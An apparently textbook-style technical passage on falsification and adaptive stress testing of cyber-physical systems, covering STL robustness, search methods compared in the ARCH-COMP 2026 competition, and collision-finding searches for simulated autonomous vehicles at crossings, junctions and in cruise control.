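An STL formula combines comparisons such as speed < 120 using "not", "and" and "or". It can also use time operators such as "always" and "eventually", each with a start and an end time.

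A finite run can refute an "eventually" claim only if the claim has an end time. Another ARCH model has five cars in a line. One of its requirements is that, at every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars reaches 15 at some point in the next 30 seconds. In STL this is always[0,70] eventually[0,30] (gap ≥ 15), and a 100-second run is long enough to check it.

Robustness turns a formula and a run into a number. Writing ρ for robustness, the rules are:

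- ρ(speed < c) = c − speed, at the moment in question
- ρ(not A) = −ρ(A)
- ρ(A and B) = the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
- ρ(A or B) = the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
- ρ(always[a,b] A) = the smallest value of ρ(A) between times a and b
- ρ(eventually[a,b] A) = the largest value of ρ(A) between times a and b.

The definition is recursive. Each rule uses only the robustness of the smaller formulas inside it, so a program can score a long requirement by starting with the comparisons and working outwards.

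If the car's top speed in the first 20 seconds is 113, the comparison has a value of 120 − 113 = 7 at that moment and a higher value at every other moment. "Always" takes the smallest value, so the robustness is 7. The run met the requirement if the robustness is positive and broke it if the robustness is negative, but a robustness of zero doesn't determine which happened.

Falsification then becomes an ordinary minimisation problem, in which the tester looks for inputs that push the number below zero.

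### When one signal hides another

Robustness works less well when a requirement mixes quantities with different units. The competition's requirement AT6a is that if engine speed stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, road speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the requirement's robustness is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B).

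Suppose a run has a peak engine speed of 3,200 and a peak road speed of 30 in the first 4 seconds. Then ρ(A) = 3,000 − 3,200 = −200 and ρ(B) = 35 − 30 = 5. The robustness is the larger of −ρ(A) = 200 and ρ(B) = 5, which is 200. Engine speed alone determines this score, which would be the same if road speed had peaked at 20 or 34.

To break this requirement, the car must pick up speed quickly while its engine turns slowly. But the score at first rewards only a slower engine. A gentler run in which engine speed peaks at 2,900 and road speed at 25 scores 10, which looks much better than 200, although the car is now further from the road speed it needs. Once the engine stays below 3,000, the score switches to road speed and the search can still succeed, but by then it has used many runs finding ways to make the car drive slowly.

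The units determine which signal dominates. If we measure engine speed in thousands of revolutions, the first run scores the larger of 0.2 and 5, so road speed now determines the score. Researchers call this the scale problem. An engineer can rescale each signal by its usual range, but must know the ranges to do so, and the best scaling may differ between requirements.

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) avoids comparing the two numbers. Its method handles requirements of the form "always (A or B)" and "always (A and B)". It treats A and B as two slot machines and chooses before each run whose robustness to reduce. The reward is the fraction by which that part's score has fallen so far, which doesn't depend on the units. A fall from 200 to 150 earns 0.25, and a fall from 5 to 2 earns 0.6. Breaking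 "A or B" requires both parts to be false at the same moment, so while the search works on A, it counts only the moments when B is already false.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues multiplied some of the models' outputs by powers of ten and adjusted the requirements to match, which changes only the units. For two groups of rescaled requirements, the established tool Breach averaged less than one success in 30 trials, while both versions of the new method averaged about 28. The gains were much smaller on other benchmarks, and one version sometimes did worse than Breach.

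ForeSee, a tool by some of the same researchers, uses Monte Carlo tree search, as the ACAS X team did, but its tree is made of parts of the requirement instead of seeds. It computes a number for one chosen part and only "true" or "false" for the others, so it never compares numbers in different units. However, a part with only a truth value cannot guide the search.

### From a signal to a few numbers

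Because a pedal can move at any moment, a 50-second run at the competition's time step of 0.01 seconds has 5,000 throttle values and 5,000 brake values, far too many to search over directly. Testers therefore search over only a few control points, which are pedal positions at fixed times, and compute the rest with a formula. The signal may hold each value until the next control point or follow a smooth curve between them.

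*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, evenly spaced over 50 seconds, so each input is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the car reaches 119.6 within 20 seconds, and the robustness is about 0.4. With full throttle at all seven points, it reaches 120.2 and breaks the requirement. In the first run, the throttle starts to fall at the third control point, at 16.7 seconds, just before the 20-second deadline.

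Using few control points makes the search easier but excludes any failure that needs faster pedal changes. Coarse inputs are often enough to find a failure, though. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) bases its method on the observation that simple, coarse inputs either violate typical requirements immediately or do so after small changes.

The shape of the input signal can matter more than the search algorithm. Requirement AT51 is that the car must stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds whenever it shifts into it. In ARCH-COMP's free format, where entrants design their own signals, random search broke AT51 in one of ten trials, after 923 runs. In the fixed format, where pedal inputs jump between constant values, it succeeded in all ten, after 20.5 runs on average. Sudden pedal movements probably cause the quick gear changes that the requirement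 forbids.

### Simulated annealing

A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck in the first local minimum it reaches. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse input so that it can escape:

1. Choose random control points, run the simulator and record the robustness r.
2. Change the control points to get a new candidate, run it and record its robustness r′.
3. If r′ is lower than r, move to the candidate. If it is higher, move anyway with probability exp(−(r′ − r)/T).
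4. Reduce T, called the temperature, and go back to step 2. Stop when the robustness is negative or the runs are used up.

Suppose the current run scores 7 and the candidate scores 9. At a temperature of 4, the search accepts the candidate with probability exp(−0.5), or 61%. Once the temperature has fallen to 0.5, the probability is under 2%. The search therefore becomes less likely to move to a worse run as the temperature falls.

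The scale problem also arises here. If engine speed determines the score, a small change to the throttle might raise the score by 50. At a temperature of 4, the search would accept such a change about four times in a million, so it would rarely escape a local minimum.

Annealing needs no model of the car and very little computation between runs, but it can waste many runs around a local minimum. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats 300 iterations without improvement as a sign that the search is stuck there.

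### Bayesian optimisation

Annealing bases each move on the current score and discards most of the earlier ones. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to every input tried so far and its score. For any untried input, the model gives a predicted robustness and a margin of uncertainty, which is small near past runs and large far from them. The search runs the most promising input on the simulator, adds the result to the data and fits the model again.

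An input with a higher predicted robustness can be more likely to fail if the model is less certain about it. Suppose the model predicts a robustness of 5 for one input, with a standard deviation of 1, and 12 for another, with a standard deviation of 10. The first has less than one chance in a million of being below zero and the second has about a 12% chance, so a search for failures should try the second.

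The ARCH entrant Ψ-TaLiRo uses a version called ConBO-LS. It starts with 100 sampled inputs, then chooses the rest one at a time. It also tries to break all of a model's requirements together, since a run that nearly breaks one may tell us something about another.

### Surrogate models

If one simulation takes an hour, 1,500 of them take two months. A surrogate is a fast approximation of the simulator, learned from a few real runs. The tester searches the surrogate for a failure, then runs the failing input on the real simulator. If the real run also fails, the search ends. Otherwise, the tester adds the run to the data, improves the surrogate and searches again.

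The second step is essential because a surrogate can fail where the real system does not. If the surrogate instead misses a region where the real system fails, the error is harder to catch because the search may never try an input there.

The ARCH tools build different surrogates. ARIsTEO starts from a single real run and predicts each output from a weighted sum of recent outputs and inputs. FlexiFal trains a decision tree, which divides the possible inputs into regions and predicts a robustness for each. FReaK fits a linear model to quantities derived from the car's state, so an exact solver can find the lowest-scoring run directly. FalCAuN learns and checks an automaton, which is a diagram of states and transitions. Surrogates can also help estimate failure probabilities, which is harder because one confirmed failure is not enough.

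### The 2026 competition

Eight tools entered in 2026: Ψ-TaLiRo, ForeSee, ARIsTEO, FlexiFal, FalCAuN, ATheNA, and two newcomers, CRLFal and GLLMPro. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs.

The benchmarks had 30 requirements. Apart from the transmission and the line of cars, the models were an engine's fuel control, a levitating magnet, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and five synthetic systems. Entrants ran ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. CRLFal used at most 100, and ConBO-LS divided its 1,500 among all of a model's requirements.

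The table gives fixed-format results for four transmission requirements. AT6b resembles AT6a but allows a road speed of up to 50 for 8 seconds. Each entry is the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations in those trials. The last row is from 2025, when FReaK last took part.

| Tool | Search method | AT1 (speed below 120) | AT51 (first gear) | AT6a | AT6b |
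|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0 | 10 (21) | 10 (157) | 10 (472) |
| ATheNA | simulated annealing | 0 | 10 (86) | 10 (131) | 9 (294) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,132) | 10 (10) | 10 (305) | 6 (782) |
| ARIsTEO | surrogate | 0 | 10 (14) | 10 (270) | 4 (982) |
| FlexiFal | surrogate | no result | 10 (78) | 10 (228) | 10 (265) |
| ForeSee | tree search over the formula | 8 (473) | 10 (34) | 10 (108) | 10 (252) |
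| CRLFal | reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (41) | 10 (34) | 10 (53) |
| GLLMPro | language model | 10 (1) | 10 (36) | 10 (31) | 9 (317) |
| FReaK (2025) | surrogate | 10 (4.5) | 10 (18) | 10 (25) | 10 (17) |

Random search does surprisingly well. On AT6a it needed about half as many runs as Bayesian optimisation, and on AT6b it succeeded in every trial while Bayesian optimisation and ARIsTEO often failed. These are the requirements that mix engine speed with road speed, so the scale problem is a likely cause. A search guided by a misleading score can do worse than one that uses no score. ForeSee, designed for that problem, beat random search on both requirements, though by less than a factor of two.

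AT51 is difficult for a different reason, which is that gears are whole numbers, so robustness stays constant over large regions and then jumps. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues point out that, for such requirements, these plateaus give an optimiser little guidance on where to search next.

None of 15,000 random runs broke AT1, so the share of inputs that fail is below about 1 in 5,000, with 95% confidence. AT1 looks like the easiest requirement to break, since a person would simply press the accelerator to the floor. But the car barely exceeds 120 even at full throttle, so a failing input needs several control points near their limits at once. If five of them each had to be in the last tenth of their range, only one random input in 100,000 would qualify.

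Across all the models, only two requirements were not broken in 2026. One is that the steam condenser's pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 in the last five seconds. The other is SB2, one of the synthetic requirements, which nobody had broken in 2025 either. This isn't evidence that the two requirements hold, since FReaK had broken the condenser requirement in all ten of its free-format trials in 2025, after 45 simulations on average.

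### Comparison with 2025

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for 2025. FReaK was the strongest entrant by a wide margin, ranking first on 20 of 21 requirements in a comparison that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues later made from the 2025 free-format results. FReaK did not take part in 2026, which makes progress hard to judge. On AT6a and AT6b, no 2026 entrant matched its 2025 figures.

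Small differences between tools are weak evidence that one is better. ForeSee needed 57 simulations on average for AT6a in 2025 and 108 in 2026, although both reports describe the same settings. With only ten trials, chance may well explain the difference.

The averages also leave out failed trials, which can make a weak result look fast. In the free format, ARIsTEO broke AT6a in five of ten trials in 2025, with a mean of 24 simulations. In 2026 it succeeded in all ten, which is a better result even though the mean rose to 211. Not all entrants kept to the limit of 1,500 simulations, since one of the 2025 averages for a synthetic model is 7,000.

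The organisers named no winner in either year. They advise engineers to choose a tool that suits their needs, which seems right because the ranking changes so much between requirements.

### Checking the failures

Anyone with the simulator can rerun a claimed failure. ARCH-COMP entrants therefore submit the inputs that produced each claimed failure, and since 2021 the organisers have put these through a separate checker. It tests whether the inputs stay within the allowed range, whether the run breaks the requirement and whether the reported robustness matches the run. The checker is independent of the tools, but Tanmay Khandait, who operated it in 2026, also belongs to the Ψ-TaLiRo team.

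The checker confirmed every success in the table except FlexiFal's on AT6a and AT6b, for which the report records no check. Elsewhere it rejected some of the failures FalCAuN reported, because FalCAuN samples signals only at intervals and can miss what happens in between. It also rejected ARIsTEO inputs whose throttle was just under a limit of 61.2 until ARIsTEO's team rounded it to exactly 61.2 for submission. The checker doesn't yet support the F-16, and the 2026 report lists the synthetic models as unsupported too.

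A claim about how many inputs fail is harder to check than a single failure. Part-X, another algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the inputs into regions and estimates what share of them break the requirement, with 95% confidence limits. For AT52, the second-gear version of AT51, both limits are zero in the fixed format. But Part-X found a failure in each of its ten trials, and random search needed only 74 runs on average to find one, which suggests a share of about 1.3%. These limits must therefore be wrong. Khandait and colleagues publish them without analysing them in depth. Even a correct share would not be a failure probability, because real drivers don't choose pedal positions uniformly at random.

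### Guidance beyond the score

Some entrants used more than black-box access. ATheNA combines robustness with a second score that its developers write by hand for each requirement, and in both years they reverse-engineered the models to write it. For AT51, they ignored robustness and steered the first three throttle points towards 35%, 0% and 50%, with the brake pressed hard, which comes close to specifying the failing input by hand.

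This is a reasonable way to use an engineer's knowledge, but it doesn't show what a search can do with a sealed system. It also didn't always help. In the free format, ATheNA broke AT51 in five trials in 2026, compared with one for random search, but in the fixed format it needed four times as many runs as random search.

The language models had a different advantage in that they could read the signals' names. GLLMPro broke AT1 on its first simulation in every trial. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured how much names matter, using their own tool and a small model, GPT-5 nano. When they gave the model only numbered inputs and scores, it broke AT1 in nine of ten trials, after 25 simulations on average. When they added the requirement and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it succeeded in every trial, after 1.4 simulations on average.

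With a larger model and more information about each run, their tool matched or beat the best 2025 entrants on 14 of 21 requirements, using at most 100 simulations per trial. But it never found a violation of the free-format version of AT51. Each step on the transmission also took about 82 seconds, so the tool saves time only when simulations are slow. The models may have seen these benchmarks in training, since they have been public for years.

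CRLFal did well on all four requirements in the table, but its neural network uses the car's outputs during the run to set the next pedal positions, rather than working from a single score per run.

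## A car at a pedestrian crossing: searching when the state is visible

The searches for ACAS X failures had no access to the aircraft's positions. A road simulator can often report everyone's position and speed after each step, which lets a search react to them. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared searches with and without this information on one simple scene.

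A car drives towards a pedestrian crossing on an otherwise empty two-lane road. The system under test is its driving policy, a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The IDM is a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues changed it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stay behind, so the car stops at the crossing. Otherwise the car aims for 25 miles per hour. It ignores anyone still on the kerb. Koren and colleagues knew this was unsafe, but they wanted to test the search rather than design a good car.

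At each step, the search sets six numbers for each pedestrian: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions. A filter smooths the measurements before the driving policy receives them. The disturbance model gives all six numbers a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so the pedestrian is most likely to keep walking at about 1.4 metres per second whatever the car does, with no measurement error. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real pedestrians may respond to the car.

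There are three scenarios. In the first, a single pedestrian starts 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane. In the second, the pedestrian starts 4 metres away. In the third, two pedestrians start on opposite sides of the lane, one 2 metres from its centre and the other 5 metres.

### A network that chooses the disturbances

Deep reinforcement learning stores the search's strategy in a neural network. For each pedestrian, the network here takes four inputs, the position and velocity relative to the car in two directions. It returns a mean for each disturbance, and the search draws the actual disturbances from a normal distribution around those means. Training repeats four steps:

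1. Run simulations with the current network until they add up to 4,000 time steps.
2. For each disturbance, estimate how much better the rest of the run went than runs from that state usually go.
3. Adjust the network's weights to make the better disturbances more probable.
4. Limit the size of the adjustment, so that one lucky batch can't ruin the strategy.

The reward is the same as in the aircraft version, with two changes. A run that ends without a collision loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. Each earlier step subtracts log(1 + M) instead of the negative log-likelihood, where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations the disturbances, taken together, lie from their means.

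Koren and colleagues compared the network with the seed-based tree search from the aircraft tests. The table shows the number of calls to the simulator's step function and the score of the best collision. Scores in brackets exclude the sensor noise.

| Scenario | Tree search: calls | Tree search: score | Network: calls | Network: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 4.9 million | −131 (−71) | 800,000 | −62 |
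| One pedestrian, 4 m | 18,500 | −38 (−15) | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16 million | −161 (−104) | 1 million | −52 |

The published call counts for tree search are the average over 100 searches, multiplied by 100. Koren and colleagues added this factor to represent the calls needed for confidence in the result, but they describe no such factor for the network. Using these counts, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the network needed less than 1% as many calls as tree search, but in the second scenario the figure is 43%. Without the factor, the network used about a sixth as many calls as tree search in the first scenario and a sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second. In the second scenario, a pedestrian who simply keeps walking gets hit, so there is little for the network to learn. The tree search counts also stop at the first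 collision, which favors tree search in the comparison.

The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the penalty log(1 + M) doesn't rank runs by likelihood. In the toy example from the start, four pushes of 2 get a total penalty of 4.4 and one push of 8 gets only 2.2, although the single push is far less likely. The penalty is also too large for small errors. An error of a tenth of a standard deviation lowers the logarithm of a normal density by 0.005, but its penalty here is 0.095. Tree search can't use its seeds to set the sensor noise to exactly zero, so these small penalties add up over a run.

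The pedestrians' paths are better evidence that the network finds more likely collisions. In the first scenario, tree search finds a collision in which the pedestrian nearly stops and then turns sharply into the car. In the network's collision, the pedestrian follows a smoother path that needs less acceleration.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* that this first network needed the simulator's internal state and a new search for each starting position. They replace it with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the run so far. The new network takes only the starting conditions and its own previous disturbance as input, which removes both drawbacks.

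### Collisions the car could not avoid

In the first and third scenarios, the pedestrian walked into the car's path in a way that gave the designer nothing to fix. Only the second exposed a fault in the car, which should have been monitoring the kerb. The search reported all three because its reward counted any collision as a failure.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, narrowed the definition to collisions for which the car was responsible. They took their test of responsibility from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules proposed by engineers at the company Mobileye. If everyone followed the rules, no collisions would occur. RSS starts with a safe following distance:

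d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of whoever is ahead, and ρ is the response time. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during the response time and must then brake at b₁ or harder. Whoever is ahead brakes at no more than b₂. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero. A similar formula covers sideways distance.

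Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. From then on each party must respond properly, usually by braking, and a party that doesn't is responsible for any collision. A car can therefore hit someone without being responsible. In one simulated run, the car braked hard but the pedestrian walked into its front corner, and the car's behaviour was proper under RSS at every step.

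Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. For other runs, they replaced the distance penalty with a term based on that fraction, to guide the search towards improper driving. (The printed formula subtracts the fraction, which would discourage improper driving, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

One network was trained with each reward, and 1,000 runs were sampled from each network. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In a typical collision found with the original reward, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. In one found with the RSS reward, sensor noise leads the car to drive straight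 at a pedestrian without stopping.

### Who decides what counts as responsibility

In this experiment, the testers chose which RSS rules to apply, how hard a car must brake, and how much improper driving makes it responsible. They set the response time to zero because the simulated car has no built-in delay. They warn industrial users to choose the parameters carefully because these choices affect which failures the search finds.

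The choice of required braking can change whether the same behaviour counts as proper. At 25 miles per hour, with a response time of zero and a pedestrian who isn't moving along the road, the required braking of 0.7 g gives a safe distance of 9 metres. Halving the required braking doubles that distance to 18 metres. A car that starts braking 12 metres away would be proper under the first setting and improper under the second.

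A manufacturer has an obvious interest in the first setting, while someone who lives beside the crossing might prefer the second. RSS is an engineering model rather than a law, so a court or regulator may use a different standard from either. Under the rules, the car is also judged by the pedestrian's actual position, although it acts on sensor data. That makes sense for a complete vehicle, but if one company supplies the sensors and another the driving policy, they may well disagree about who was responsible for a failure.

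A tester should therefore publish the parameters along with the failures. The tester should probably also keep the collisions that the filter excludes, because a more cautious car might have avoided some of them even where the rules didn't require it to.

### Failures unlike those already found

AST also tends to return variations of a single failure in driving scenes. Corso and colleagues used tree search to find 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, defining a failure as a car coming within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to a car, typically one that had already stopped.

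They then gave each failure a bonus for being different from earlier ones. To compare two paths, the program cuts each into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment and averages the distances between matching centres. With the bonus and the same number of iterations, the 25 failures included four in which the car came too close to a pedestrian through its own fault and six in which the second car came too close to the first. The pedestrian still caused the other 15.

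When the reward includes a bonus for unusual failures, the highest-scoring failure is no longer the most likely one, and the size of the bonus determines how much likelihood the search gives up. Distance between paths is also a crude measure of variety, since two very different mistakes by the car can produce similar paths. The study used the responsibility reward and the bonus separately and left combining them to future work. *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2019) also reports more varied and relevant failures at a crossing from changes to the reward.

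### Random trees and adaptive cruise control

If a simulator reveals its state and can return to an earlier one, the search doesn't need a reward at all. It can try to reach as many different situations as possible. A rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which comes from robot path planning, does this as follows:

1. Pick a random target state.
2. Find the state in the tree that is closest to the target.
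3. From there, apply a disturbance that moves the simulation towards the target.
4. Add the resulting state to the tree, and repeat until a branch reaches a failure.

The second step makes the tree spread. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) explains that the chance of extending a state is proportional to the volume of targets closer to it than to any other state in the tree, so the tree grows most often from states at the edge of a large empty region.

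In *Computationally Efficient Safety Falsification of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues used random trees to test adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one ahead. The disturbance is the leading car's acceleration, within realistic limits, and a failure is a rear-end collision. They treated each controller as a black box.

An ordinary search tree found no collisions. It often reached states that Koschi and colleagues call unsafe, where a collision is unavoidable if the leading car makes an emergency stop, but it then kept exploring in all directions instead of making that car brake. In their improved forward search, the leading car brakes as hard as it can as soon as the tree contains an unsafe state.

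Another search ran backwards, starting from unsafe states and looking for safe ones that lead to them. A black-box controller can't run in reverse, so the search guesses what the following car did one step earlier. It then runs the real controller forward from the guessed state and keeps the guess only if the run still ends in an unsafe state.

The table gives the number of collisions in 100 runs against three controllers. The first is a simple feedback rule, the second is based on the IDM, and the third has dedicated collision avoidance.

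| Search | Feedback rule | IDM | Collision avoidance | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 1 | 11 | 0 | 9 to 18 s |
| Ordinary tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83 to 85 s |
| Forward tree with unsafe states | 94 | 13 | 0 | 11 to 82 s |
| Backward tree | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.3 to 0.5 s |

The improvement came from knowing which states make a collision unavoidable, not from the tree alone. Against the IDM controller, Monte Carlo found about four times as many collisions per hour of computing as the improved forward tree.

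The backward search usually stopped after one step, a tenth of a second, so its starting states are only just safe. The controller mishandles these states, but the search doesn't show that the controller would ever reach them. In one longer search, Koschi and colleagues found a collision that begins with the cars 238 metres apart, but even there the following car starts at 43 metres per second, above its set speed of 30.

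The backward search also needs a simulator that can start in any state. However, it found a fault that the forward search had missed. A fourth controller had a formal guarantee that it would never cause a collision, but the backward search led to the discovery of an error in its generated code. After the error was corrected, the search found no collisions.

*Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) points out another advantage of trees. A tree search can stop extending an unpromising branch early and use the time on a better one, while a search over complete runs gives every run the same length.

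### How much of the state space a search has covered

A tree that fills the state space suggests a way to decide when to stop testing. State-space coverage measures how well the visited states represent all possible states. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a version that lays a grid over the state space:

C = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(dⱼ, δ) / δ

The grid has n points with spacing δ, and dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest visited state. Coverage is 1 if the search has visited every grid point and 0 if no visited state is within δ of any grid point.

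A low value is hard to interpret because many states may be unreachable. Suppose each push in the toy example must lie between −2 and 2. After four steps the position must lie between −8 and 8. If the grid runs from −40 to 40 with a spacing of 1, a perfect search visits 17 of the 81 points and scores 21%. A poor search of a system that could reach the whole range might also score 21%. The tester can't tell the two apart without knowing which states are reachable, and this is usually unknown for a black box.

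One remedy is to track how much coverage each new state adds and stop when coverage levels off. But coverage also levels off when the search is stuck, for example because only a rare sequence of disturbances reaches the next region. Unreachable states also slow the tree's growth, because when targets fall among them, the search keeps selecting the same states at the edge of the reachable region, where the tree has no room to grow.

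Star discrepancy instead measures how evenly the visited states are spread. If a region makes up 10% of the state space but contains 40% of the visited states, its discrepancy is 0.3. The star discrepancy is the largest such difference over all regions. Neither measure depends on how dangerous the visited states are. A search could visit a thousand evenly spaced states with the car far from the crossing and miss the few in which a pedestrian is about to step out.

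### Restarting from promising states

The miss distance in the crossing reward guides the search, but some failures have no obvious distance to measure. Without one, the search is rewarded before a failure only for choosing likely disturbances, so it learns to keep everything normal. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, removed the distance term and started the pedestrian 6 metres from the centre of the lane, where only unlikely behaviour leads to a collision. Their hardest version also halved the time step, which doubled the number of decisions to 100.

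Go-Explore, an algorithm developed for difficult video games, keeps a pool of points that earlier runs have reached. It is more likely to choose points with a good estimated reward and points it has rarely tried. It returns to the chosen point, explores at random from there and adds anything new to the pool. Koren and Kochenderfer return to a point by replay, as the ACAS X search did, so they don't need the simulator's state. They report that Go-Explore found collisions in scenarios where tree search and deep reinforcement learning failed.

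To keep the pool small, the program groups points by time step and the rounded value of the latest disturbance. These two values are a crude substitute for the state. A pedestrian on the kerb and one in the middle of the road fall into the same group if both have just accelerated by the same amount at the same time step, and the program keeps only one of them.

The collisions found by this random exploration can be needlessly unlikely. A second phase improves them with the backward algorithm, which trains a network from a known failure. Training starts near the end of the failing run, where a collision is easy to cause. Each time the network does well from one starting point, training moves to an earlier one, until it reaches the beginning of the run. The network can depart from the original run, so it can find a more likely version of the same collision.

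### Splitting a junction into pairs

When the state is visible and there are few possible states, a tester can calculate the probability of failure from each of them. Write v(s) for that probability. It is 1 if s is a failure and 0 if the run has ended safely. For any other state, it is the average over the next step:

v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′)

Dynamic programming solves this equation for all states together, working back from the failures. The solution can then guide the choice of disturbances. Suppose a driver usually holds speed, which leads to a state with a failure probability of 0.001. One time in 100 the driver accelerates, which leads to a state with a failure probability of 0.5. Then v(s) is about 0.006, and acceleration accounts for 0.005 of it. A search for realistic failures should therefore choose acceleration about 83% of the time, in proportion to its share of v(s). Corso, Lee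 and Kochenderfer (2020) prove in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* that with exact values of v this rule produces only failing runs, in the same proportions as real failures.

The number of states limits the method. The test scene is a car turning left at a T-junction without a traffic light. Even on a coarse grid, each vehicle has 900 possible combinations of position, speed, lane and turn signal. Two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, which is manageable, but five have about 590 trillion.

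The method therefore splits the five-vehicle scene into four pairs, each with the car under test and one other vehicle, and solves each pair separately. A neural network then combines the four solutions, weighting each according to the situation and adding its own estimate for effects that no pair captures. It learns the weights from simulations of the full scene.

The new method caused a collision in 16.7% of runs in the two-vehicle scene and 22.2% in the five-vehicle scene, compared with 0.8% and 0.11% for Monte Carlo. Choosing disturbances uniformly at random caused collisions in 3.3% of five-vehicle runs, but those collisions were far less likely under the disturbance model. In one of the new method's collisions, another driver switches on a turn signal and then drives straight on, which leads the car to turn too early.

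These are large gains, but exact values of v would have made every run fail. The collisions were also somewhat less likely than those from Monte Carlo, which occur in their true proportions. Both gaps arise because the grid is coarse and the network's combination of pairs is only an estimate. Corso and colleagues also let only one of the other drivers do something unusual in each step, which cuts the choices from 2,401 to 28. Steps last 0.18 seconds, so two drivers can still make mistakes at almost the same time.

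### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

The network at the crossing needed 800,000 simulation steps, which is practical only if each step is fast. A detailed simulator that models the sensors and runs the full driving software may be far slower. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first finds a failure in a faster, less detailed simulator, then uses the backward algorithm to adapt it to the detailed one.

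As with a surrogate, a failure in the fast simulator may not occur in the detailed one. The backward algorithm starts near the end of the run, where simulations are short, so it can often reject such a failure with little computation. If it moves the starting point back five times in a row without producing a collision, it drops the failure and tries another.

The table shows how many steps the search needed to find a collision at a crossing. The fourth column shows the results when the search also reused the network it had trained in the simulator that takes less compute.

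| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Detailed steps: direct search | Detailed steps: transfer | Detailed steps: transfer with trained network | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| All values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter on the sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |

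Transfer with the trained network cut the number of detailed steps by 66% to 94%. The total number of steps rose in two of the three cases, so the method saves compute only if the less detailed steps take little enough of it. In the last case, a less detailed step must take less than about 38% of the compute of a detailed one, which real simulators should easily achieve. However, Koren and colleagues give a single figure for each search, so it is unclear how much luck affected the results, and both simulators in these three cases are simple. They also ran the method on NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, as a proof of concept.

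Like a surrogate, a fast, simplified simulator can miss real failures. If it doesn't model the camera, it will miss a collision that depends on a confusing reflection. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) passes information in both directions between a simplified simulator and a detailed one, so results from the detailed simulator also guide the search in the simplified one. *SAVME* (2023) uses a simulator with many settings for its level of detail, and learns which settings to use while it searches for failures.

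Developers retest a system after each change, and they can also reuse what they learned from testing earlier versions. In his 2021 thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Anthony Corso reuses the failure probabilities learned in earlier tests and reports that later tests then need fewer samples.

### Learned adversarial traffic

The simulated pedestrian's behaviour followed a normal distribution that the testers chose by hand. Recent methods give the other road users more realistic controls or learn their behaviour from recorded traffic.

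Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained a network to drive a hostile car that makes the cars behind it crash while staying safe itself. The network receives 346 numbers, including readings from simulated laser scanners, and controls the car's steering and acceleration. They compared this approach with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the inputs that worked best.

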